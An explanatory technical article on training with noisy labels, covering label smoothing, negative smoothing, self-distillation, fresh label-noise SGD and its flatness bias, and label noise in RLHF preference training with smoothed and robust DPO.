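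Label smoothing seems a strange remedy for wrong labels because, on average, it has the same effect on the loss as replacing a share α of the labels with random ones. In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) point out that it is nearly the reverse of backward correction, which gives negative weights to classes other than the given label. The table compares the two methods for two classes and ρ = 0.2.

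| Method | Weight on recorded label | Weight on other label | Average weight on "dog" for a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Backward correction | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.00 |

Backward correction restores the clean target on average, while smoothing moves the target further from it. Yet smoothing helped in experiments with nominally 20% symmetric noise. At α = 0.1, it raised a 32-layer ResNet's test accuracy from 57.1% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.4% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 70.9% to 71.6% at the best α, while forward correction reached 73.4%. Loss correction also generally did best on the CIFAR datasets, but only when its assumed noise level was set high.

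### Smoothing as shrinkage

Lukasik and colleagues explain the gain as regularization. The smoothed loss is proportional to

ℓ_y + (α/((1 − α)K)) Σ ℓ_k

where ℓ_k is the loss under label k and y is the recorded label. The added sum doesn't depend on the recorded label. For a linear classifier with cross-entropy, it is smallest when every weight is zero, so it discourages large weights much as a ridge penalty does.

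They illustrate this with two well-separated clusters of points, with 5% of the labels in one cluster flipped. The flipped labels pulled the boundary of a logistic regression toward that cluster. Label smoothing and an ordinary penalty on large weights each moved it back toward the best position.

Lukasik and colleagues' other example, linear regression on the labels, doesn't explain the gain in accuracy. If the features have mean zero, smoothing multiplies every weight by 1 − α, so all the class scores shrink by the same factor and the highest-scoring class stays the same. A ridge penalty can change which class scores highest because it shrinks the weights most in directions where the features vary little, which is where noise does the most damage. Any benefit from smoothing therefore has to come from the way cross-entropy penalizes confident predictions, and they leave the exact link to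 shrinkage open.

Smoothing also doesn't stop a network from memorizing. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the smoothed loss for a photograph of a dog labeled "cat" is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.91. A network that can fit each photograph separately will still label this one "cat", but with less confidence.

The networks in these experiments had not reached that point. Without smoothing, the CIFAR-100 network reproduced only 17.9% of the wrong training labels and classified 39.9% of the mislabeled images correctly. At α = 0.2, these figures were 8.3% and 53.0%. The results are good evidence that smoothing helps partly trained or limited networks, but they provide little evidence about networks that interpolate.

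### Negative smoothing

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *To Smooth or Not?* that a negative α often works better when the noise rate is high. With three classes and α = −0.3, the target becomes 1.2 for the recorded label and −0.1 for each of the others.

Symmetric noise itself acts like smoothing. Averaged over many similar photographs of dogs, the noisy labels have the same weights as clean labels smoothed at strength ρK/(K − 1). If α* is the strength that works best on clean labels, the additional smoothing that brings the total to α* is

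α = 1 − (1 − α*)/(1 − ρK/(K − 1))

This α is positive when ρ is below α*(K − 1)/K and negative above that. With ten classes and α* = 0.1, the sign changes at ρ = 0.09, and α is 0.05 at 5% noise, −0.16 at 20% and −1.7 at 60%. If clean labels need no smoothing, so that α* = 0, the result is exactly backward correction.

The next table shows the highest test accuracy that Wei and colleagues recorded during training, using a ResNet34.

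| Dataset | Symmetric noise | Ordinary training | Smoothing | Negative smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 86.5% | 90.2% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 82.7% | 83.8% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 48.2% | 55.2% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 38.3% | 41.6% | 46.6% |

The two papers don't conflict, because Lukasik and colleagues' experiments used 20% noise. At 60% noise, positive smoothing still beat ordinary training, but by less than negative smoothing did.

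The formula predicts the trend better than it predicts the best value of α. In a separate series on CIFAR-10, accuracy at 40% and 60% noise was highest with α = −6, which is far below what the formula suggests for any sensible α*. Such extreme values also make the gradients several times larger, so part of the gain may come from an effectively higher learning rate.

Like backward correction, negative smoothing has a loss with no lower limit, so raising confidence in a wrong label keeps reducing the loss even after a large network has memorized that label. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend training with ordinary cross-entropy first, so that the network learns the common patterns, and then switching to negative smoothing. They report accuracy at the best point in training, so their results don't show how much of the gain would remain after memorization.

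Negative and positive smoothing performed similarly on human labels. Negative smoothing was ahead by 0.2 points on the worst CIFAR-10 labels, 0.8 on Clothing1M and 2.8 on CIFAR-100N. When the noise rate is unknown, the safest course is to try both signs on held-out data. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) tested only smoothing strengths from 0 to 0.2, using noisy sentence-difficulty labels. A strength of 0.1 worked best, and 0.15 or more made predictions worse.

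### Learning from a teacher's predictions

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the probabilities predicted by another, the teacher. It usually serves to compress a large model into a small one. In self-distillation, the student and teacher have the same architecture, so any gain has to come from the targets.

Suppose a training set contains 100 similar photographs of dogs, 20 of them labeled "cat". A teacher that can't treat each photograph separately will give all 100 a probability of about 0.8 for "dog". The student trains on that 0.8 target even for the 20 mislabeled photographs. Label smoothing at α = 0.2 would give those 20 a target of 0.1 for "dog".

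*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) describes distillation as smoothing with a different distribution for each example. This difference matters with noisy labels because a teacher can reverse a wrong label, while moderate uniform smoothing can't. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found another difference when pretraining language models. Distillation helped most on words that were hard to predict, whereas a calculation suggests that smoothing should help most on easy ones. That comparison didn't involve label noise.

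In Lukasik and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, self-distillation helped more than smoothing. The 32-layer ResNet reached 64.0% accuracy as the student of an unsmoothed teacher, compared with 60.7% with smoothing. *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) goes further by letting the targets move away from the recorded labels during training, and reports that this makes the model more robust to noise.

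### What theory proves about self-distillation

Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, analyze a student whose loss gives weight ξ to the teacher's predictions and 1 − ξ to the recorded labels. In linear regression, let both models use a ridge penalty c. Along a direction with singular value s_i, the student's weight is the teacher's weight multiplied by

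1 − ξc/(s_i² + c)

This barely changes the strong directions and shrinks the weak ones further. In the two-dog example with c = 0.01, the teacher multiplies the label error in the weak direction by 3.9. A student with ξ = 1 multiplies that same label error by 0.76 and keeps 99.8% of the teacher's weight in the strong direction.

The student also loses more of any real signal in the weak directions, so its variance falls but its bias rises. Das and Sanghavi prove that the best student beats the best ridge regression if the signal is concentrated in the strong directions and the noise is large enough. In other cases, distillation does not improve on a well-chosen ridge penalty. For example, if all the singular values are equal, the student only shrinks every weight by the same factor, as a larger ridge penalty would.

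The best ξ grows with the noise and can exceed 1, which puts a negative weight on the recorded labels. At ξ = 1.5, if the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.8, the target for "dog" is 1.2 for a mislabeled dog and 0.7 for a correctly labeled one. The negative weight offsets the influence that each recorded label had on the teacher.

For classification with two classes, Das and Sanghavi prove that there is a range of noise rates in which the student gets everything right and the teacher errs on every mislabeled example. At one regularization strength, the proven range is 37.5% to 46.1%. Solving their equations at 40% noise for one choice of similarity between photographs shows how this works:

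| Photograph of a dog | Teacher's probability for "dog" | Student's probability for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled "dog" | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Labeled "cat" | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| New, not in the training set | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Within the range, the teacher's predictions have shifted toward the wrong labels but don't fully match them. Averaging those predictions raises the predicted probability of "dog" for the mislabeled dogs back above 0.5. Below the range, the teacher already classifies every photograph correctly, and above it, the student reproduces the teacher's errors.

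The last row shows a limitation of the theorem, which treats the training set as the whole population, so its accuracies describe only photographs that have recorded labels. The same equations imply that the teacher would already classify a new dog correctly. So the theorem proves that distillation can correct training labels, but it doesn't prove that the student predicts better than the teacher on new photographs.

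The evidence for better predictions comes from their experiments, which trained an output layer on a frozen pretrained ResNet34. The next table shows the student's gain over the teacher on test images, in percentage points, with symmetric noise and ξ = 1.

| Noise rate | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 1.34 | 0.47 |
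| 50% | 8.54 | 2.11 | 1.12 |

On Caltech-256 at 50% noise, raising ξ to 1.5 increased the gain to 10.0 points. Teacher and student used the same fixed weight decay at every noise rate in these tests. A teacher with stronger weight decay might have closed part of the gap.

### When the teacher has memorized the errors

If the teacher has fully memorized its training labels, it gives a dog labeled "cat" a probability close to 1 for "cat". Its predictions then repeat the recorded labels, so the choice of ξ makes no difference. The regression formula gives the same result, because as c approaches zero, the teacher interpolates, the multiplier approaches 1 in every direction, and the student becomes identical to the teacher.

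The experiments above mostly avoided this problem. An output layer on frozen features can memorize far less than a whole network, and Lukasik and colleagues' unsmoothed CIFAR-100 network had reproduced fewer than a fifth of the wrong labels. Neither result shows that distillation would help a network trained until it fits every label.

Stopping the teacher's training early should help, because its predictions then still reflect the common patterns. The teacher could also label images it didn't train on. Kaplun and colleagues did this in 2022, using a group of teachers trained on noisy labels to label a new dataset for a student.

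### Does smoothing make a worse teacher?

A more accurate teacher doesn't always produce a more accurate student. Müller and colleagues trained one teacher on MNIST with dropout and another with label smoothing instead. The teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower test error (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher one (0.91% against 0.74%).

They attribute this to lost information about how classes resemble one another. A teacher trained without smoothing might give one image of a dog a probability of 0.08 for "cat" and another 0.01, and the student can learn from the difference that the first looks more like a cat. Smoothing pushes all the wrong classes toward the same probability, which removes most of this information. On CIFAR-10, students of smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes worse, than students trained directly with smoothed labels. *Is Label Smoothing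 Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes the general claim. It found that smoothing the teacher left the student's accuracy similar or slightly better.

Müller and colleagues used clean labels. With noisy labels, a teacher's small probabilities may also reflect errors it has learned, so evening them out with label smoothing could help. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, Lukasik and colleagues found that training the teacher with label smoothing raised the student's accuracy by 0.5 points for a 32-layer ResNet and 1.3 points for a 56-layer one. Training the teacher with forward correction raised it by 2.7 and 2.0 points, respectively.

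They report that smoothing the teacher gives much larger gains on CIFAR-10, of 6.5 and 9.1 points. But the accuracies they give for students of unsmoothed teachers, 80.44% and 77.98%, are the same as those they give elsewhere for networks trained without distillation. If those figures are really the undistilled baselines, the CIFAR-10 gains combine the effects of distillation and smoothing, and only the CIFAR-100 results isolate the effect of smoothing.

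## Why can adding fresh label noise improve training?

Fresh label noise, in which the training procedure draws new errors at every step, keeps changing a network's weights after it has fitted its training labels. In some models, these changes lead to a solution that predicts better. The wrong labels in earlier sections stayed fixed in the dataset, so a large network could memorize them. With fresh noise at a rate of 20%, a photograph of a dog has the label "dog" on about four passes out of five and a wrong label on the others, so no network can match its label every time.

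In regression, training with fresh label noise that randomly adds or subtracts σ works as though each example had two copies, one with target y + σ and one with y − σ (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019, *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*). No model can fit both copies, and the best compromise is to predict y, so the noise doesn't change the best prediction for each training example. It also doesn't correct fixed errors, because if the recorded y is wrong, the best compromise is still that wrong number.

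### How the noise produces a drift

Let f_i be the model's prediction for example i, and let the loss be half the squared error. At each step, the procedure picks B examples and adds a fresh error ε_i with variance σ² to each target. The gradient for one example is

(f_i − y_i − ε_i) ∇f_i

At a perfect fit, f_i equals y_i, so only −ε_i ∇f_i remains of each example's gradient. This fresh noise keeps the parameters jittering, whereas ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) stops there because every example's gradient is zero.

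The jitter depends on H, the Hessian (second-derivative matrix) of the training loss. At a perfect fit,

H = (1/n) Σ ∇f_i ∇f_iᵀ

and the covariance of the gradient noise is (σ²/B)H. The noise is therefore strongest where the loss curves most sharply, and it vanishes in directions that keep the fit perfect.

Take a direction in which H has eigenvalue h, and let x be the distance from the perfect fit. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηh and adds a random amount with variance η²σ²h/B. These two effects balance when the variance of x is

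ησ²/(B(2 − ηh))

or about ησ²/(2B) for a small learning rate. The eigenvalue drops out because steep directions have more noise but also a stronger pull back. A displacement x raises the training loss by ½hx², so the jitter in this direction adds ησ²h/(4B) on average. Adding up all directions gives

(ησ²/4B) × trace of H

where the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. All perfect fits have the same loss without noise, but jitter costs less at fits with a smaller trace. The average gradient therefore has a small component that points along the set of perfect fits, toward a smaller trace.

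Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, derive the same penalty. Blanc and colleagues' version looks different, with a drift of η² times the gradient of the trace term instead of η²/4. They use the full squared error and set σ² = 1 and B = 1. Dropping the ½ doubles every gradient, which has the same effect as doubling η, and (2η)²/4 = η². (Their informal summary multiplies the penalty by the noise's standard deviation where the algebra gives its variance, but both equal 1 in their theorem.)

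At high learning rates, ηh is no longer negligible, and the penalty is heavier on large eigenvalues. At ηh = 1.8, just below the limit of 2 where training becomes unstable, Damian and colleagues' full formula gives a penalty 2.6 times as large as the simple formula does. They also calculate that momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, makes the penalty ten times as strong when momentum is set to its usual value of 0.9.

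The drift requires many perfect fits with different traces of H. At the interpolation threshold there may be only one perfect fit, and in that case the parameters can't drift. In linear regression, ∇f_i is the input, so H is the same for all parameter values. There is therefore no drift at any model size, and fresh noise can't remove the error peak.

### A model with two weights

The simplest model with a drift has two weights, u and v, and predicts uv. If the target is 1, every pair with uv = 1 fits perfectly and has trace u² + v². The trace is 16.06 at (4, 0.25) and reaches its minimum of 2 at (1, 1).

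Let e be the difference between the prediction and the noisy target. A training step changes u to u − ηev and v to v − ηeu, and multiplying out gives

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (u² − v²)

Without noise, e is zero at a perfect fit and the weights stay at (4, 0.25). With noise, e² averages about σ², so u² − v² shrinks roughly as exp(−η²σ²k) over k steps. The table uses this formula with η = 0.001 and σ = 1, so the target is 0 or 2 at random.

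| Steps | u | v | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 16.06 |
| 1 million | 2.46 | 0.41 | 6.19 |
| 2 million | 1.60 | 0.63 | 2.94 |
| 3 million | 1.21 | 0.82 | 2.15 |
| 5 million | 1.03 | 0.97 | 2.00 |

If a disturbance at the start moves the weights slightly off the set of perfect fits, they return within a few hundred steps, whereas the drift takes millions of steps.

Moving from (4, 0.25) to (1, 1) reduces the trace but doesn't change the model's predictions, which depend only on uv. A smaller trace helps only in models where it also changes the predictions for new inputs.

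### When a smaller trace means fewer features

One such model is a linear predictor that writes each weight as w_j = u_j² − v_j². A weight of 1 could be 1 − 0 or 5 − 4. The trace contains u_j² + v_j², which is 1 in the first case and 9 in the second. The smallest possible value of this sum is |w_j|, so minimizing the trace means minimizing a weighted sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favors solutions that use few features. Statisticians use a method called the Lasso to favor such solutions deliberately. *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation* (Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion, 2022) proves that a continuous-time version of training with fresh label noise solves a Lasso problem.

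*Shape Matters* (HaoChen et al., 2020) studies a similar model whose weights are squares, v_j², and in which only r of the d features matter. It proves that SGD with fresh label noise finds those r features from about r² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, however large the starting weights are. The theorem requires very large noise and a learning rate that falls in three stages.

Adding Gaussian noise of the same variance to every parameter doesn't work. HaoChen and colleagues showed that with n ≤ d/3, the parameters never settle into a stable distribution, even if the correct weights are all zero. Unlike Gaussian noise, label noise changes each v_j in proportion to its size. Raising a weight by 10% and then cutting it by 10% leaves 99% of it, so repeated label noise shrinks any weight that the data don't support.

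They saw a similar contrast when they trained a VGG19 image network on CIFAR-100 with large batches, which add little noise. Fresh label noise improved the validation error by about 15% and matched the result of small-batch training, while Gaussian noise improved the error by only about 2%.

Blanc and colleagues proved only that the parameters start to move in the right direction. Their analysis covers about η^−1.6 steps, in which the parameters move about η^0.4. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, followed the drift for about η⁻² steps, long enough for the parameters to reach the point it leads to. As η goes to zero, the random path converges to a smooth flow along the set of perfect fits, driven by the gradient of the trace. Their theorem has the factor of ¼ derived above, although their informal introduction has ½.

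For the model with w_j = u_j² − v_j², they proved that training with fresh label noise and a constant, sufficiently small learning rate recovers κ relevant features from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d. Gradient descent without noise, started from large weights, needs a number proportional to d. With n examples, its expected error is at least 1 − n/d times the error from always predicting zero, as in the earlier regression formula without label noise. For d = 10,000 and n = 500, this lower bound is 95% of that error. With the same d and κ = 10, κ ln d is about 92, although the theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant.

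These proofs assume that the recorded targets are exactly right. If some contain fixed errors, the flow still moves among models that reproduce those errors. Muthukumar and colleagues found that interpolators with a small sum of absolute weights are bad at fitting such errors without harming their predictions, so in this model fresh noise could make the fixed errors more harmful.

### Networks with weak signals

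Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, studied a different benefit. In their two-class model, one part of each input contains a weak signal that determines the label, and the other part contains random background. All the recorded labels are correct, but the background has so many dimensions that a network can recognize each training example by its background alone.

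They proved that ordinary gradient descent reaches a training loss near zero but has a test error of at least 24%, where guessing gives 50%. They then flipped a small, fresh random selection of labels at every step. The training loss stayed well above zero, but the test error fell to at most

2 exp(−Cd/n²)

where C is a constant and d is the dimension of each part.

All the examples share the signal, so flipping a few labels hardly changes the total push toward learning it. Each background belongs to a single example, so flipping that example's label reverses some of what the network has learned about the background. Over many steps, these reversals limit memorization while the network learns the signal.

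The guarantee holds at a particular point in training and only when d is much larger than n². Huang and colleagues also tested a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 images with added high-frequency noise. Fresh label noise always helped, and helped more as the images became noisier.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, analyzed networks that start in the "lazy" regime, where training barely changes the weights and the network behaves like linear regression on fixed features. Fresh noise makes the second layer's weights fluctuate, which gradually shrinks the first layer's weights, much as the noise shrank u² − v² above. The network leaves the lazy regime after a number of steps proportional to 1/(η²σ²). On CIFAR-10, fresh flips at rates of 5% to 20% raised a ResNet-18's accuracy by about 1.5 points. They trained it without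 weight decay or momentum, so the gain might be smaller in a well-tuned setup.

### Do flatter solutions predict better?

A solution is flat if the loss curves little around it, and the trace is one measure of flatness. Damian and colleagues provide the best evidence that flatness matters for this method. They started ResNet18s from two solutions that fitted every CIFAR-10 training label but predicted poorly. One came from full-batch training and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other had a test accuracy of 48% because the network had first memorized random labels. They then trained both networks with fresh label flips at a rate of 20%. The trace fell, and test accuracy rose to that of ordinary SGD from the first solution and to within 1% of it from the second.

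Accuracy and the trace were strongly correlated in these runs, but that doesn't prove a smaller trace caused the improvement. Fresh noise also reduces confidence and disrupts memorization, as in Huang and colleagues' model.

The wider evidence on whether flatness predicts test performance is mixed. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison of more than 40 measures, in which measures of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, were the best predictors. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), which focuses mostly on transformers, found that sharpness predicted test performance poorly. Sharpness instead correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases sharper solutions did better on data unlike the training set.

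*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that whether the flattest solutions generalize can depend on a small detail of the architecture. Each input is a list of d features, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. For a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input), all of the flattest solutions, meaning those with the smallest trace, predict well given slightly more than d examples. With bias terms, one of the flattest solutions is a look-up table in which each training example activates its own neuron. This solution fails on every input outside the training set, while another that is equally flat labels every input correctly.

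They tested this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which reduces the loss and its sharpness together. With one example per batch, SAM tends to find solutions with a small trace, as fresh label noise does. SAM failed to find a good solution for the network with bias terms. For a network with a simplified normalization layer, it found one even though equally flat bad solutions existed, so flatness alone cannot explain that success.

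Fresh noise doesn't always lead to flatter solutions either. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that SGD minimizes the fluctuations of its gradient, with a penalty of η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. For a single output at a perfect fit, this is the trace penalty above. With several outputs, the two differ if some targets are noisier than others. (Xu and colleagues use "label noise" for both fresh errors and fixed errors that the model can't fit.)

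Suppose a model predicts two targets, 3 and 1, as u₁v and u₂v. If both targets are equally noisy, training drifts to the flattest solution, where v² = 2.24 and the trace is 8.9. If only the second target is noisy, training drifts to v² = 1, where the trace is 12, so a model that started at the flattest solution would become sharper. Xu and colleagues saw the same tendency in several kinds of network, including transformers, as they made the noise less even across outputs.

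### When the drift hurts or comes too late

A preference for few features hurts when many features matter. Suppose a dog's age is the sum of its muzzle greyness and eye cloudiness, so the true weights are 1 and 1. The training set has one dog, with measurements (1, 0.9) and a correctly recorded age of 1.9 years. The model has weights w_j = u_j² − v_j², and training starts from large, balanced values of u_j and v_j. Gradient descent without noise finds weights of about 1.05 and 0.94. With fresh label noise, the model drifts to the flattest fit, which has weights of 0 and 2.11. For a new dog with measurements (1, 0), whose true age is 1, the model trained without noise predicts 1.05 and the one trained with noise predicts 0.

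The drift may also be too slow to matter. In the uv model, its speed is proportional to η²σ²/B. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes the drift take 100 times as many steps, so a schedule that lowers the learning rate soon after the network fits its data may stop most of the drift. If each batch averaged 256 independent noisy targets, the drift over the table's first million steps would take 256 million. More noise speeds up the drift but also increases the jitter. In Huang and colleagues' model, learning the signal takes more steps than ordinary gradient descent needs to fit the training set.

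Blanc and colleagues suggest adding the penalty directly to the loss to avoid the wait. SAM is another direct approach, but it requires two forward and backward passes per step, while drawing new labels adds almost no compute.

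## What follows for training on human feedback?

Developers train chat assistants partly on human judgments about which of two answers is better, and many of these judgments are wrong or disputed. Random mistakes mainly increase the amount of data that training needs, as they do with photographs. Mistakes that most annotators share are more dangerous, because extra data doesn't remove them and a correction for random noise can make them worse. Double descent has little direct relevance to this kind of training, which often stops before the model fits every label.

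### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether dogs can eat grapes. An annotator reads two answers, A and B, and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual description of such choices, gives each answer a score r, called its reward, and sets

P(annotator picks A) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers annotators chose, using the two-class cross-entropy loss. If the model gives answer A a reward 1.39 higher than answer B, it predicts that annotators pick A 80% of the time. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high rewards. A penalty of strength τ keeps the language model close to a reference model, which is usually the same language model before this stage.

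Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It relies on the fact that the best language model under the RLHF objective gives each answer y a probability π(y) proportional to

π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/τ)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability. Solving for the reward gives τ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers is τh, where

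h = ln(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

DPO therefore minimizes ln(1 + e^(−τh)) directly. A wrong label swaps the chosen and rejected answers, which makes training push h the wrong way.

### Carelessness or disagreement?

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reported that its annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) lists noise rates for later datasets: 19% to 37% for crowd workers, 15% to about 41% for AI judges and 21% to 37% for reward models.

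An agreement rate doesn't show why people disagree. Suppose every pair has one correct choice, and each annotator independently chooses wrongly 16% of the time. Two annotators then agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of pairs. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people prefer a detailed answer about grapes and 16% prefer a short one. Two randomly chosen annotators again agree 73% of the time.

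Asking the same people the same question twice would distinguish careless annotators from people with settled preferences. Careless annotators would repeat their choice only 73% of the time, while people with a settled preference would always repeat it.

Only careless choices are noise in the sense used in earlier sections. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the true preference as the share of people who would choose an answer. Under that definition, the 16% who like short answers aren't wrong, and their labels help measure the size of the majority.

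The figures for AI judges and reward models need a further adjustment, because they measure disagreement with human labels. If 16% of those labels are random errors, a judge that disagrees with 28% of all the labels is wrong on about 18% of pairs, according to the earlier formula for noisy error.

### Do these systems fit every preference?

Reward models can overfit quickly. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers to each prompt, so every answer appeared in several comparisons. When they shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They therefore put all of a prompt's comparisons in the same batch and trained for one pass, which gives the model little chance to memorize individual labels.

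DPO carries a different risk when each pair has only one label. If 80% of people prefer A to B, the best model under DPO's objective multiplies the reference model's odds of B over A by (0.2/0.8)^(1/τ), which is 1/16 at τ = 0.5. With one label, the recorded preference is 100% for whichever answer the annotator picked. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the odds of the other answer are then multiplied by zero whatever the value of τ, so the penalty no longer holds the model near the reference. Collecting five labels per pair would help, but all five would still favor A about a third of the time, which would make the multiplier zero again.

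They suggest that RLHF is less exposed to this problem because its reward models underfit in practice, which keeps the reward gaps finite. Their alternative to DPO, called IPO, gets a similar effect from the squared loss

(h − 1/(2τ))²

The IPO loss is lowest at a finite h, where h is how much training has changed the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. At τ = 0.5, fitting a label exactly multiplies the rejected answer's odds by 0.37 instead of zero. IPO can still fit a wrong label, but doing so changes the model's answers less.

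The argument about DPO describes where training would end if it ran indefinitely and could adjust each answer separately. Real runs stop sooner, and adjusting one answer affects others. The argument therefore shows the direction in which DPO moves a model, but not how far a typical run moves it.

### Where double descent applies

The linear theory applies almost directly to IPO, one kind of preference training. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that IPO is ordinary linear regression if a language model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Each row is the difference between the two answers' features, and every target is 1/(2τ).

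Flipping a label is equivalent to reversing the sign of its target. Random flips at rate ρ therefore multiply the average target by 1 − 2ρ and add noise with variance ρ(1 − ρ)/τ². At τ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, that variance is 0.64. With independent features of variance 1, the earlier formula gives an added error of 5.8 when the number of features is 90% of the number of pairs.

Preference datasets are usually far from that point. Gao and colleagues used one with 161,000 training comparisons, while the last layer of a seven-billion-parameter language model typically has about 4,000 features. With those numbers, the same formula gives an added error of about 0.02.

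If developers train the whole network, it has far more parameters than there are comparisons in the training data, but the parameter count doesn't determine where the threshold is. A large network may fit only some of its labels in one pass through the data, and double descent is then only an analogy. The closest evidence comes from the earlier LoRA study, which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on news categories instead of preferences. The flipped-preference experiments below each used one or two model sizes, so they can't show whether a peak exists.

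### Flipping preferences on purpose

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and to continue helpful dialogues. To get a correct preference for every pair, they trained a much larger reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the preferences and trained with DPO. They measured quality by win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

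Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, the trained model beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, training made the model worse.

The classical factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)² may explain why the damage appears only at high noise rates. It implies that 100,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 36,000 clean ones at 20% noise, 16,000 at 30%, 4,000 at 40% and 1,000 at 45%. If a few thousand clean comparisons are enough for these tasks, the win rate should fall slowly at first and then sharply as noise increases.

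At the same noise rate, random flips did similar harm to two other kinds of noise, one with more mistakes on pairs of similar quality and one that imitated the errors of an imperfect reward model. Stronger regularization didn't help. Raising τ sometimes lowered the win rate, and more dropout lowered it considerably. Discarding pairs with low-confidence preferences helped with some kinds of noise.

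The same reward model supplied the correct labels and judged the results, so the experiment measures the harm from labels that disagree with the reward model's scores but can't detect flaws in the scores themselves. If the reward model scored long answers too highly, DPO would train the language model to write long answers, and the win rate would rise.

### Smoothed and robust DPO

Let ℓ(chosen) be the DPO loss on a pair as recorded, and ℓ(rejected) the loss if the recorded choice were reversed. Two remedies combine these losses with opposite signs. Smoothed DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing to preferences:

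(1 − ρ)ℓ(chosen) + ρℓ(rejected)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the two-class version of backward correction instead:

[(1 − ρ)ℓ(chosen) − ρℓ(rejected)] / (1 − 2ρ)

As in the earlier correction for dogs and cats, the noise cancels on average. If ℓ₊ is the loss under the correct preference and ℓ₋ the loss under the reversed one, the expected numerator is

(1 − ρ)[(1 − ρ)ℓ₊ − ρℓ₋] + ρ[(1 − ρ)ℓ₋ − ρℓ₊]

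The ℓ₋ terms cancel, leaving (1 − 2ρ)ℓ₊, and dividing by 1 − 2ρ gives the clean loss.

Since ℓ(rejected) = ℓ(chosen) + τh, the smoothed DPO loss is the ordinary DPO loss plus ρτh, which discourages large reward gaps. The robust DPO loss is the ordinary loss minus ρτh/(1 − 2ρ), which encourages them.

In the next table, p is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice, and the middle columns show how strongly each loss pushes toward that choice at ρ = 0.2. The last column assumes that 80% of people prefer A, 20% of labels are flipped at random, and data are unlimited.

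| Loss | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.8 | Push at p = 0.99 | Learned preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 68% |
| Smoothed | 0.30 | 0 | −0.19 | 61% |
| Robust | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 80% |

All three losses rank A first, but robust DPO recovers the true preference, while smoothing moves further from it. Smoothing has the advantage when each pair has only one label and the network can fit each pair separately. It stops raising p at 0.8, whereas robust DPO keeps raising it at every value and so aggravates the problem that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe.

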